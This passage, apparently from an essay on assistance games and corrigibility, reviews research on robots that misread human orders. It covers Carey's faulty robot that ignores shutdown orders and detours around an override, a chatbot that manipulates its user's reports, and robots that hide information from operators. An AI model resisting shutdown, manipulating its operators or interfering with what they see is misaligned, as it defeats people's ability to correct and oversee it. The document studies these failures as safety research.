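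Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The best possible robot acts on the average of its updated belief about the weights, and its A is not negative in any round. It obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is not, it gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it obeys only when her order is the best one available. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

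So blind obedience limits the robot to the quality of the human's own decisions. In the hotel example, the disobedient Rob also tracks Alice's preference for comfort more closely than an obedient Rob would, because her mistakes no longer affect its booking. All of this assumes that Rob's model of her is correct.

### A reason the robot cannot represent

Now suppose that Alice never makes a mistake. One trip in ten takes her to the town where her sister lives. The cheap hotel there is near her sister's flat, so it is worth 10 more to her than the comfortable one. Rob's features include comfort and price, but not how close a hotel is to her sister.

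Rob receives the same mixture of orders as before and makes the same calculations. It again overrules one order in ten, but this time those orders were right, and each refusal loses 10. A is now −1, although Rob still calculates that it is 1. Rob cannot tell from the orders which situation it is in.

The relevant reason is Alice's wish to be near her sister. If she had not cared about that, she would have ordered the comfortable hotel and Rob would have booked it. She does care, so she orders the cheap one, but Rob books the comfortable one anyway. Her reason changes her order but not Rob's action, because Rob can interpret the order only as a mistake. This is a failure of receptivity, like that of Tony, who recognised everybody's pain except yours. A blindly obedient Rob would have booked the right hotel, because Alice had already recognised the reason when she chose it.

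Milli and colleagues give an example of an order that the robot cannot make sense of. The robot chooses among three acts with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). We can think of them as hotels scored on comfort and location, where 0 is average. If s is the sum of the human's two weights, the hotels are worth −s, 0 and s to her. The third is best if s is positive, and the first is best if s is negative. The middle hotel is never strictly best, and it ties with the others only when s is zero. So a robot that estimates s as anything other than zero will never follow an order to book the middle hotel.

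Repeating the order does not help. If the robot thinks the human is noisily rational, it calculates the chance of her ordering the middle hotel as:

1 / (1 + e^(s/β) + e^(−s/β))

This is the same for s and −s. Each such order makes the robot think that she cares less about comfort and location, but gives it no evidence of which way she leans. A robot that initially leaned slightly towards the third hotel would still book it after she had asked for the middle one a hundred times. If the model had a third feature for being near her sister, on which the middle hotel scored 1 and the others 0, the robot could explain the order just by inferring that this feature had a larger weight than s.

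The simulations in the paper used ten acts per round, ten features and a noise level β of 2, with the features and the human's weights drawn at random from bell curves. A robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and its A could be negative, meaning it would have done better to obey blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but its A was still positive and eventually reached the maximum.

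This is probably because each extra feature gives the robot another weight it can adjust to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure should include too many features rather than too few. That seems right for the simulations, but their irrelevant features were unrelated to the relevant ones. In a real kitchen or town, features tend to be correlated, so a robot may mistake which feature is the human's reason.

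### Estimating preferences without a prior

The robot in these simulations used maximum likelihood, picking the weights that made the human's orders most probable and ignoring any prior belief about her. In theory this is worse than averaging over an accurate belief, but it has two properties that are useful if the model may be wrong.

The robot follows the human's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best one. It therefore follows the first order whenever some other robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would.

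The other is that it does not need to know how noisy her orders are. Doubling both the noise level and all her weights leaves the probability of every order unchanged. Doubling the weights also does not change which act is best, so a robot with the wrong noise level still chooses the same act. The theoretically best robot lacks this protection. If it overestimates the noise, it relies too little on her orders and too much on its prior.

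This protects the robot only against a wrong noise level, not against other errors in its model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any realistic model of human behaviour will contain errors. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong or badly wrong conclusions about what someone wants. They derive exact conditions under which the standard models still lead to correct conclusions.

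People often depart from those models because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines a person whose choices improve until they are, on average, almost as good as the best ones. Even then, an observer can in general work out only which act she prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others. Rob would know which hotel to book, but not which to try next if that one were full.

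### Ten orders on trial

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. During a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulations, the robot does whatever the human says. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order had been the only one it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with a correct model should nearly always have obeyed, so if the robot would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of the orders, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of the human's preferences.

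In the simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The method works with the three hotels. If Alice asks for the middle hotel three times in ten, the robot finds that it would have followed only seven of her orders and goes back to obeying. But the method fails when there are only two hotels. Each order then makes sense on its own, because some preferences favour the cheap hotel and others favour the comfortable one. The robot therefore passes the trial and then starts to overrule Alice whenever she visits her sister.

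The trial can detect only orders that no preference in the model would justify, and such orders become rarer as the number of features grows. If nine unrelated features describe ten acts, each act is the best under some set of weights. So in a simulation like the paper's, with ten acts, the trial would never reveal that one of ten features was missing.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes the trial for a different reason. In each round the human picks the better of two acts. The robot's software has a single label for both, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly during the trial. Afterwards, whenever it decides to do what the label stands for, it does the worse act. If the better act is shutting down, it will ignore every order to shut down.

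### A plus sign instead of a minus sign

Carey's main example concerns a simpler mistake. A robot can take a safe act, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Her preference parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50 to her. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error makes the robot calculate the risky act's value as 2 + 52θ. The robot's model doesn't allow for errors in its reward function.

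A faulty robot thinks the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human tells it. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human cannot make up for this however she gives her orders.

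A shutdown button would not solve the problem. Carey shows this by adding a stage after the robot has chosen the risky act but before anything has happened, when the human can order it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0, while a faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. Like the order for the middle hotel, the order to shut down is not for the best act under either value of θ. The robot assumes that the human picks a random act less than 1 per cent of the time, and it takes the order to be one of these random choices. A random choice is equally likely for both values of θ, so the robot learns nothing from the order and carries on.

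In terms of the off-switch game, the faulty robot is certain that the act is good, so its deference incentive Δ cannot be positive.

The relevant reason here is θ, which is decisive against the risky act when θ is 1. The robot represents this reason, but as an overwhelming reason in favour of the act. The Rob that thought Alice always chose the wrong thing responded to her reason, though in the wrong direction. Carey's faulty robot takes the risky act whatever the value of θ, so its behaviour does not vary with the human's reason.

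The wrong sign would not matter if the robot considered more values of θ. If it thought that θ could also be −1 and the human ordered the safe act, it would infer that θ was −1, calculate the value of the risky act as 2 − 52 = −50, and take the safe act. Its errors about θ and the formula would cancel out. The sign error causes harm only because the robot's model can't represent an act this bad, so this model also leaves out a possibility, though it doesn't leave out a feature.

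Defenders of assistance games could reply that the robot should allow for programming errors. This works well in Carey's example. Suppose the faulty robot assigned a 10 per cent probability to its sign being wrong, and assumed that the human chose at random 1 per cent of the time. It would then expect her to order the safe act with probability 0.995 if the sign was wrong and θ was 1, but only 0.005 otherwise. After hearing that order, the robot would be about 91 per cent sure that the risky act was worth −50, and would obey her.

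Carey accepts that uncertainty protects a robot against the errors it considers, but objects that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with all possible worlds and values, so designers will have to rely on approximations, which can contain errors of their own. Similar problems arise if the prior is wrong, or if the robot gives too much or too little weight to future rewards. A shutdown button is a last resort, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being correct.

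### An override that does not depend on the robot's beliefs

Carey instead proposes programming the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to, regardless of what it has calculated. The robot otherwise works as before. Carey gives the human a simple policy of always ordering the safe act, and ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

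The human can do better if she orders the risky act when θ is 0. The table compares the results of this policy with and without the override.

| θ | Robot | Probability | Reward without the override | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working or faulty | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Working | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Faulty | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | | −1.05 | 1.45 |

A robot that was never faulty would earn 1.5, so with the override the fault loses only 0.05 on average.

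The override does not make the robot more receptive. The robot still has the human's reason backwards, and would calculate that the shutdown had deprived her of 54. But her reason can now affect the outcome in a second way. She recognises it and gives the order, and code that does not depend on the robot's beliefs stops the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to people and machines together, and by their standard the pair tracks her reason even though the robot alone does not. One drawback of the override is that it would respond just as reliably to a toddler.

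But the override works only if the robot enters a situation where the human can use it. Carey describes a version of the game in which the robot can also reach the risky outcome by a path that gives the human no chance to order a shutdown. A faulty robot takes that path because it knows that it would otherwise have to obey a shutdown order, and that the human sometimes gives orders at random. This brings back both the loss of 50 and the −2.5.

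Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve this. If the reward is large, a working robot also shuts down and nobody gains anything. If the reward only compensates the robot for what it would have earned by carrying on, as in Armstrong's proposal, the outcome depends on tiny gains or losses. In Carey's simple version of that proposal, a faulty robot accepts the shutdown if the detour would leave it very slightly worse off, but takes the detour if it would end up very slightly better off, perhaps because it could reuse the button's parts.

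Carey concludes that the override should be a small module whose code people can check rigorously. The robot should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior and its reward function are wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly shows that a small set of separately specified utilities is enough to make an agent accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. Designers would still have to specify those utilities correctly, but that may be easier than specifying everything people might want.

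### Noticing that an explanation is poor

A robot might also protect itself by noticing when its model explains the human's behavior badly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that does this. In the paper's example, the arm is carrying a cup, and a woman pushes the arm away because she wants the cup further from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people but has one for distance from the table. Her push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learning robot concludes that she wants the cup lower.

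Their robot first asks how efficient the push was. People don't usually push harder than they need to. If a much gentler push would have lowered the arm just as far, she was probably trying to do something else. In terms of the noise level β, the estimate is:

β = 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) / k

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of her push, ‖u\*‖ is the strength of the weakest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount, and k is the number of directions in which she can push.

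Suppose she pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 downwards. Then ‖u‖² is 9 + 1 = 10. A push of 1 straight down would have lowered the arm just as far, so ‖u\*‖² is 1, and the estimated noise level is the difference, 9. If she had pushed only 0.3 sideways, the estimate would have been 0.09. The robot compares the estimate with measurements from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, then learns from the new push in proportion to the probability that it was about a feature the robot has.

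Twelve people tested this cautious robot against one that learned from every push. The cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the movement people were trying to teach when the task involved a feature missing from its model, but there was no significant difference when the model included the feature. Participants also reported that the cautious robot less often learned things they had not meant to teach it.

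This partly answers the objection that a misspecified robot can never find out that its model is wrong. The robot is receptive to the fact that there is a reason, although it cannot identify it. But it only avoids learning the wrong thing and does not learn the right one, so once the woman lets go, the arm returns to its old path, which is still too close to her.

How a robot should respond to an action it cannot explain also depends on what it takes the cause to be. If Rob attributes Alice's strange orders to noise, it has less reason to defer and will overrule her more often. If it attributes the same orders to a gap in its own model, it should overrule her less often, and Milli and colleagues designed their trial period to have that effect.

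In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the method to complete demonstrations of a task. They acknowledge that the method cannot show whether the robot is wrong about what people might want or about how they behave. They also tested a robot whose model included its distance from a laptop but not its distance from people. Twelve participants showed it how to keep a cup away from their bodies. Some also avoided the laptop, and from one of these demonstrations the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. When participants took a path that ignored the laptop, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation.

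Extra features make this kind of confusion more likely, because the more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely one of them is to fit a few demonstrations by accident. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem, and they think the solution is more data, and more varied data, so that no wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. Following the recommendation to include too many features makes a robot more obedient but also makes its errors harder to notice.

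They also warn that a robot can mistake misspecification in its model for slight noise in the human's choices. Rob makes this mistake when it sees a woman ask for the comfortable hotel nine times out of ten and concludes that she has a clear preference but occasionally slips.

A model that explains people well may still be a bad guide to action. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward that combines what people find acceptable with a spurious feature favoured by the training data. In one of its examples, the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it makes an AI system produce acceptable output less often. The optimisation pushes the system towards outputs with a lot of the spurious feature, which receive a high reward whether or not people find them acceptable.

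### Reversed preferences in language models

Language models can have the same problem as robots with a few hand-written features. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way of training them on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can reverse people's preferences when the model being trained is not flexible enough to express the true reward, even with unlimited data that fits DPO's assumptions about how people choose.

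The example has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, t, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. At the start t is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising t makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and no value of t makes both more likely than the third.

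Suppose nearly all the data compares the first response with the third. People mostly prefer the first, so training raises t. If t reaches 0.5, the probability of the second response, the best one, falls from 33 to 19 per cent, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. Because the model has too few dimensions, it now ranks the first response above the second, the reverse of what people prefer, even though nobody has made a sign error.

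Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables during training so that the true reward fits. In their tests on language models, it consistently matched people's preferences better than DPO. This agrees with the advice to give a robot too many features rather than too few.

No set of scores can fit people's preferences if those preferences form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which people usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. Overall, the comparisons favour a and b over c and d, but the scores that fit them best are higher on average for c and d. A system trained on those scores would favour c and d, even though every comparison it learned from was accurate.

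### Asking about a feature by name

A robot can look for gaps in what it has learned and ask about them, instead of waiting for a correction it cannot explain. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on people being consistent about the things they attend to. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might always hold it upright but pass a laptop at a different distance each time. Either the laptop does not matter to her or she was too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations, so it says that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks her for more demonstrations with that in mind.

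Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of what the robot learned rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it simply asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do. Naming the feature did no better than the other two conditions unless the robot also gave that feature more weight when it learned from the new demonstrations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot knowing what the person was paying attention to.

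A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with a choice between two movements that differ mainly in the uncertain feature. The robot discards what it thought it had learned about that feature and keeps the rest. In simulations, this improved the result after five questions by an average of 13 per cent over a standard method. In a study with twelve people, discarding the poor evidence and naming the feature each helped, and combining them helped more.

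Naming a feature in a question also affects which reasons the human expresses. If she thinks only about the laptop when she answers, the robot learns that she cares about it but not how it compares with everything else. In simulations with a single uncertain feature, the robot's model of the human's preferences improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the robot gave that feature too much weight relative to the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over other factors.

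Both methods also work only if the feature is already on the robot's list. They would help a Rob that had a feature for sisters but had never learned whether it mattered to Alice. The Rob with no such feature cannot represent sisters, so it cannot ask Alice about them.

A long list does not solve the problem either, because people will not answer questions about every item. Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task. In the earlier study, they asked it which features a typical person would consider necessary, and the robot ignored the others. In the later one, the robot's initial estimate of an irrelevant feature's weight is close to zero. That is sensible for coffee and laptops, but a particular user may care about a feature that most people would consider irrelevant.

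## Deleting files: a robot that knows what the human does not, or can change what she says

When Rob asks about a hotel, Alice already knows everything she needs to answer. Real assistants often know things their users do not, because they have read the code or searched the web. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the off-switch game to allow for this. The human is still perfectly rational and shares a payoff with the robot, but each of them may see only part of the situation.

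### The File Deletion Game

In the main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which it has. The robot can run the code, ask her first, or drop the plan for a payoff of 0. The table gives the payoff if the code runs.

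| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one just fails to delete the files.

Suppose the robot always asks. The woman cannot see the code, so her answer can depend only on her version. On version 1.0, a yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, a yes is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she says yes. Over the four equally likely situations, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

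If the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she gives the same answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. So a robot that shares her payoffs exactly, and knows that she is perfectly rational, acts without asking her half the time.

The deference incentive Δ shows why. With legacy code, running it is worth 1 on average and asking is worth −0.5, so Δ is −1.5. With modern code, asking is worth 2.5 and the robot can get only 0 without asking, so Δ is 2.5. In the hotel game, Δ could not be negative because Alice approved a booking only if it was good for her. Here, the woman approves legacy code only when it is bad for her. She says yes on version 2.0, where it fails, and no on version 1.0, where it would have worked. She reasons correctly, but her answer depends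 on only half of the relevant facts.

In this game, both players know what the human wants, but the robot doesn't know a fact about her computer. The game therefore includes the half of the tracking condition that concerns facts, which the simpler assistance games leave out.

### What a question tells the human

If the woman knows that the robot asks only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. This doesn't change her answers, but it means that they are always right. If she knew that the robot asked only about legacy code, she would reverse her answers, saying yes on version 1.0 and no on version 2.0. The average payoff would then be only 3/4, because the robot would have to handle modern code without knowing her version.

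A question conveys this only if the human understands it that way. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item quickly from a top shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the robot's operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken, which only the robot's sensors can detect. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a bracket is broken, so the retrieval looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, and she would let it go ahead.

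If the human doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning, she will let the robot go ahead even when it asks. Asking then lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that has found a broken bracket doesn't ask, and the stack falls into the aisle. But if she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will stop it. The robot assigns only a 50 per cent probability to her minding a toppled stack, but when the bracket is broken, asking still raises the payoff by an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320.

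The failure also depends on the robot having so few options. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, whereas a robot in the off-switch game could drop the plan itself. If the game is repeated, the operator will eventually find out about the bracket, but only by suffering accidents, which follow nine in ten retrievals from a broken shelf and never happen with a sound one.

### More information, less deference

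Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make the decision, even if neither knows everything that matters. If the robot knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, as in the hotel game, it can always ask without any loss. It never needs to ask if she knows nothing useful beyond what it knows, as in the problem of fully updated deference.

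They also show that giving either player more information never lowers the average payoff of the best pair of policies. This extends Good's theorem to a team of two. But the robot sometimes defers less when the human has more information.

In another version of the file game, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. The payoffs for running the code are:

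| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version. If it is a 1, running either type of code has a negative average payoff, so she says no. If it is a 2, she says yes. With code A, the average payoff is 3/3 = 1 if the robot asks and (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3 if it runs the code without asking. With code B, the averages are 1 and 1/3. The robot therefore always asks, and the average payoff is 1.

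Now suppose she can see the whole version number. She can then say yes on version 1.1 as well, which gains 3 with code B but loses 2 with code A. She can't see the code, so she would say yes to both. Asking about code A is now worth only (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, less than the 2/3 from running it, so Δ for code A falls from 1/3 to −1/3. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. Her extra knowledge raises the average payoff to 4/3, but it also makes the robot consult her less.

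Giving the robot *less* information can have the same effect. In another example, a robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices but may harm experts. If the robot can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe a robot that may face three kinds of situation, one much more common than the others. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of the two rare situations it faces, and acts without asking in the common one. With three messages it can describe every situation, so it can go back to always asking. With the printed payoffs, always asking does equally well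 in the two-message case, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie. Reducing the number of messages the human can send may also reduce deference, though in their example the robot then drops the plan more often instead of acting without her.

In all these examples, extra information or an extra message lets the pair choose better when to act, which may require the robot to ask more often or less often. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, but a designer can't assume that a robot will consult a better-informed user more.

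### Whether bypassing her can count as control

Since the tracking condition applies to the human and the machine together, the robot does not violate it just by acting without asking. One argument that the woman with the files is in control is that the outcome suits her more often when the robot doesn't ask her. If it always asks, the outcome suits her in two of the four situations, because legacy code runs only when it shouldn't. If it runs legacy code without asking, the outcome suits her in three.

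The robot's policy also depends on what she wants. If a failed deletion on version 2.0 were worth −4 to her instead of −1, running legacy code would lose 0.5 on average, and the robot would no longer run it.

But when the code is legacy code, the robot would run it on either version, so nothing she knows about her computer can affect what the robot does. Asking her would make the outcome depend on her version, but in the wrong direction, like the robot that did the opposite of whatever Alice said. So neither policy tracks the fact that matters.

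A more serious objection is that she has no chance to raise a reason that the game leaves out. She may have just remembered that she needs one of the files. If the robot asked, she could say no, but by the time she sees it running the code, the file may be gone. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs may not capture everything a person prefers, so policies that maximise the payoffs are not always desirable. She may also value being consulted for its own sake, but always asking would be better overall only if she valued each consultation at more than 1.5.

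The objection seems stronger than the argument for control. If she knows and has accepted the robot's policy, she controls the policy but not what happens to her files when the code is legacy code. If the robot can tell her which code it has, she also doesn't have to choose between a good outcome and a say in it. The robot can then always ask, she will always answer correctly, and the average payoff will be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than under either policy.

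### Shutting down when asked, and shutting down when necessary

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give definitions that make this disagreement more precise. In their model, the robot first does something that may influence the human. She then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the robot decides whether to comply.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The robot shuts down whenever the human asks it to |
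| Vigilance | The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, it would leave her better off |
| Caution | Shutting the robot down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of 0 |
| Shutdown instructability | The robot is obedient and cautious, and makes sure that she is vigilant |
| Shutdown alignment | The robot shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, whether or not she asks |
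| Non-obstruction | If her values and her requests changed, she would still do at least as well with the robot as by shutting it down |

Caution is on the list because a robot could otherwise avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. One possible chatbot manipulates its user into saying the opposite of what he wants, and then does the opposite of what he says. It shuts down exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user simply wanted it to obey him, it would give him a utility of −1, whereas shutting it down would give him 0, so it obstructs him. They prove that a robot is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values that does not affect her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

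The file-deleting robot is also shutdown aligned but not obedient. A woman on version 1.0 can expect a payoff of 1.5 from its policy and a woman on version 2.0 can expect 2, so neither has a reason to shut it down in advance. The robot does what each woman would want given the payoffs in the table, but it would not respond if she wanted something else, such as to stop it from running legacy code.

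Carey and Everitt also give four conditions that together guarantee that a robot in an assistance game is shutdown aligned. The robot must know the human's preferences from what it has observed, and it must know everything else she knew when she asked it to shut down. Its decision must determine whether it shuts down. The human must never ask for a shutdown when letting the robot continue would be better.

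These are strict conditions. The first assumes that the robot has already learned what assistance games were supposed to help it learn, and the last fails whenever the human has noticed something that the robot hasn't. Even if all four hold, they guarantee only that the robot shuts down when it should, not that it obeys.

Another of their theorems gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned robot will also follow the shutdown requests it actually receives. One condition is that the robot remains unsure whether the human would be better off if it shut down. A robot that meets the four conditions above has no such doubt, because it knows her preferences and everything she has seen. Except in trivial cases, then, the two results cannot apply to the same robot, which is the problem of fully updated deference again.

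### A robot that changes the answer

Carey and Everitt use a pair of games to show how an assistance-game robot can do harm by manipulating its operator. She has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability, and the robot must choose the matching action. If the robot leaves her alone, she reports her preference accurately. If it manipulates her, her report shifts. In the first game it goes up by one, with 2 becoming 0, and in the second it goes up by two. (The text of the example describes the second operator as accurate even when manipulated, but the robot's best policy there makes sense only if her report shifts by two.)

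A robot that knows which game it is in can infer the human's true preference from her distorted report. Its average reward is slightly more than 2/3, compared with 2/3 for a robot that leaves her alone and does what she says. This small advantage makes manipulation the best policy. But if the robot relies on the wrong model, its average reward is about −2/3. These figures fit a game in which action 0 is shutting down, worth 0, and the other actions are worth 1 if she wants them and −1 if she does not.

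The table shows what happens if the robot believes it is in the first game when it is really in the second.

| What she wants | What she reports | What the robot does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut down) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (shuts down) | 0 |

The robot gets every case wrong. It carries on when she wants it to shut down, and it shuts down when she wants the second task. A robot that left her alone and followed her report would earn 2/3 in both games without needing to know which one it was in.

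Because honesty is safe in both games, a robot that recognises how uncertain it is would rarely manipulate her. If manipulation gains only 0.01 when the robot has the right model, the robot must be more than 99 per cent sure of its model for manipulation to be worthwhile. So the harm comes from overconfidence, as it did when Rob stopped asking about hotels, but this time the robot is overconfident about how it affects what she says.

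The manipulated report still depends on what she wants, so a robot that knows how the manipulation works can learn something from it. If the robot thinks the two games are equally likely, it can infer from a report of 1 only that she wants 0 or 2. Some manipulation leaves no evidence of what the human wants. Suppose Rob could word its question so that Alice said yes 99 per cent of the time, whether or not she would like the hotel. Her answer would then depend on Rob's wording rather than her reasons, so a yes would be no evidence that she wanted the hotel.

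If Rob understands this, it has no use for such an answer, since it could book the hotel without asking. The danger is that Rob overlooks its influence on what she says. If it believes the booking's value lies between −40 and 60, it would take her yes to mean that the booking is worth 30 on average, when the average is still 10. Someone checking the records would also find her approval next to every booking.

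Here the operator still wants the same thing, but her words no longer express it. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, by contrast, the system changed what Bob wanted.

Carey and Everitt suggest treating obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints that the robot must satisfy before it pursues anything else. This would rule out manipulation that stops the human from asking for a shutdown when she should. But whether she is vigilant depends on what is really good for her, so a designer would need to know what the robot is supposed to find out in order to write the constraint exactly. They think approximations might work, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her. They also point out that a robot could satisfy all three constraints and still manipulate her about things other than shutdown, if it did enough good to make up for it.

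### Interfering with what the human sees

A robot can also affect her decision by changing what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether a robot that shares all her goals would ever do this. They say that an action interferes with her observations if it gives her less information than an otherwise equivalent action.

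Often the robot gains by telling the human more. In one example, it tries to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, on a machine that isn't keeping a log. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she wouldn't run it, for a payoff of 0. With a log she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, for an average payoff of 0.5. So the robot turns logging on, even though the log may show that the installation failed. Emmons and colleagues prove that a robot with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes.

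A robot with private information may need to hide some information from the human to help her. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only the robot knows which ones are compatible with her other software, and it can tell her only by removing entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever one she picks will work.

This seems to contradict Good's theorem. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing single actions from whole policies. Removing an entry, considered on its own, leaves her with less information. But if she knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the shorter list that the remaining versions are compatible, which she couldn't infer from the full list. They prove that some best pair of policies always exists in which the robot's policy as a whole does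 not interfere. If the robot can send her messages freely, it doesn't need to remove anything.

The second motive is to find out what she wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processor. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The robot makes one look like a graphics machine. Her choice now reveals the stronger preference, which the robot can use when it later chooses a computer for her.

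Unlike the yes that Rob extracted from Alice, this answer is evidence of her reasons, because she would have chosen differently if she had preferred the other kind of machine. The robot has become more receptive to what she wants by misleading her about the facts, and she may end up with the processor she likes less. If she could tell the robot her preference, it would have no reason to mislead her.

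The third motive is to prevent mistakes. A human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she chooses between an expected value of 4 and 0. If she is noisily rational with a noise level β of 1, she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, so the average falls to 3.86.

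Emmons and colleagues explain this partly by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The summary does better only because she can't tell from it that the choice may hardly matter, and in the model she is careless when little is at stake. A robot with a different model of her mistakes might show her the manual.

A simulation measured how many products a robot should hide from a human before she chooses one of five. Each product is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number for each product, and the robot sees the second number for some of them. When the robot saw none of the second numbers, hiding any product reduced the average payoff. When it saw more of them, it did better by hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what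 the human knows about it.

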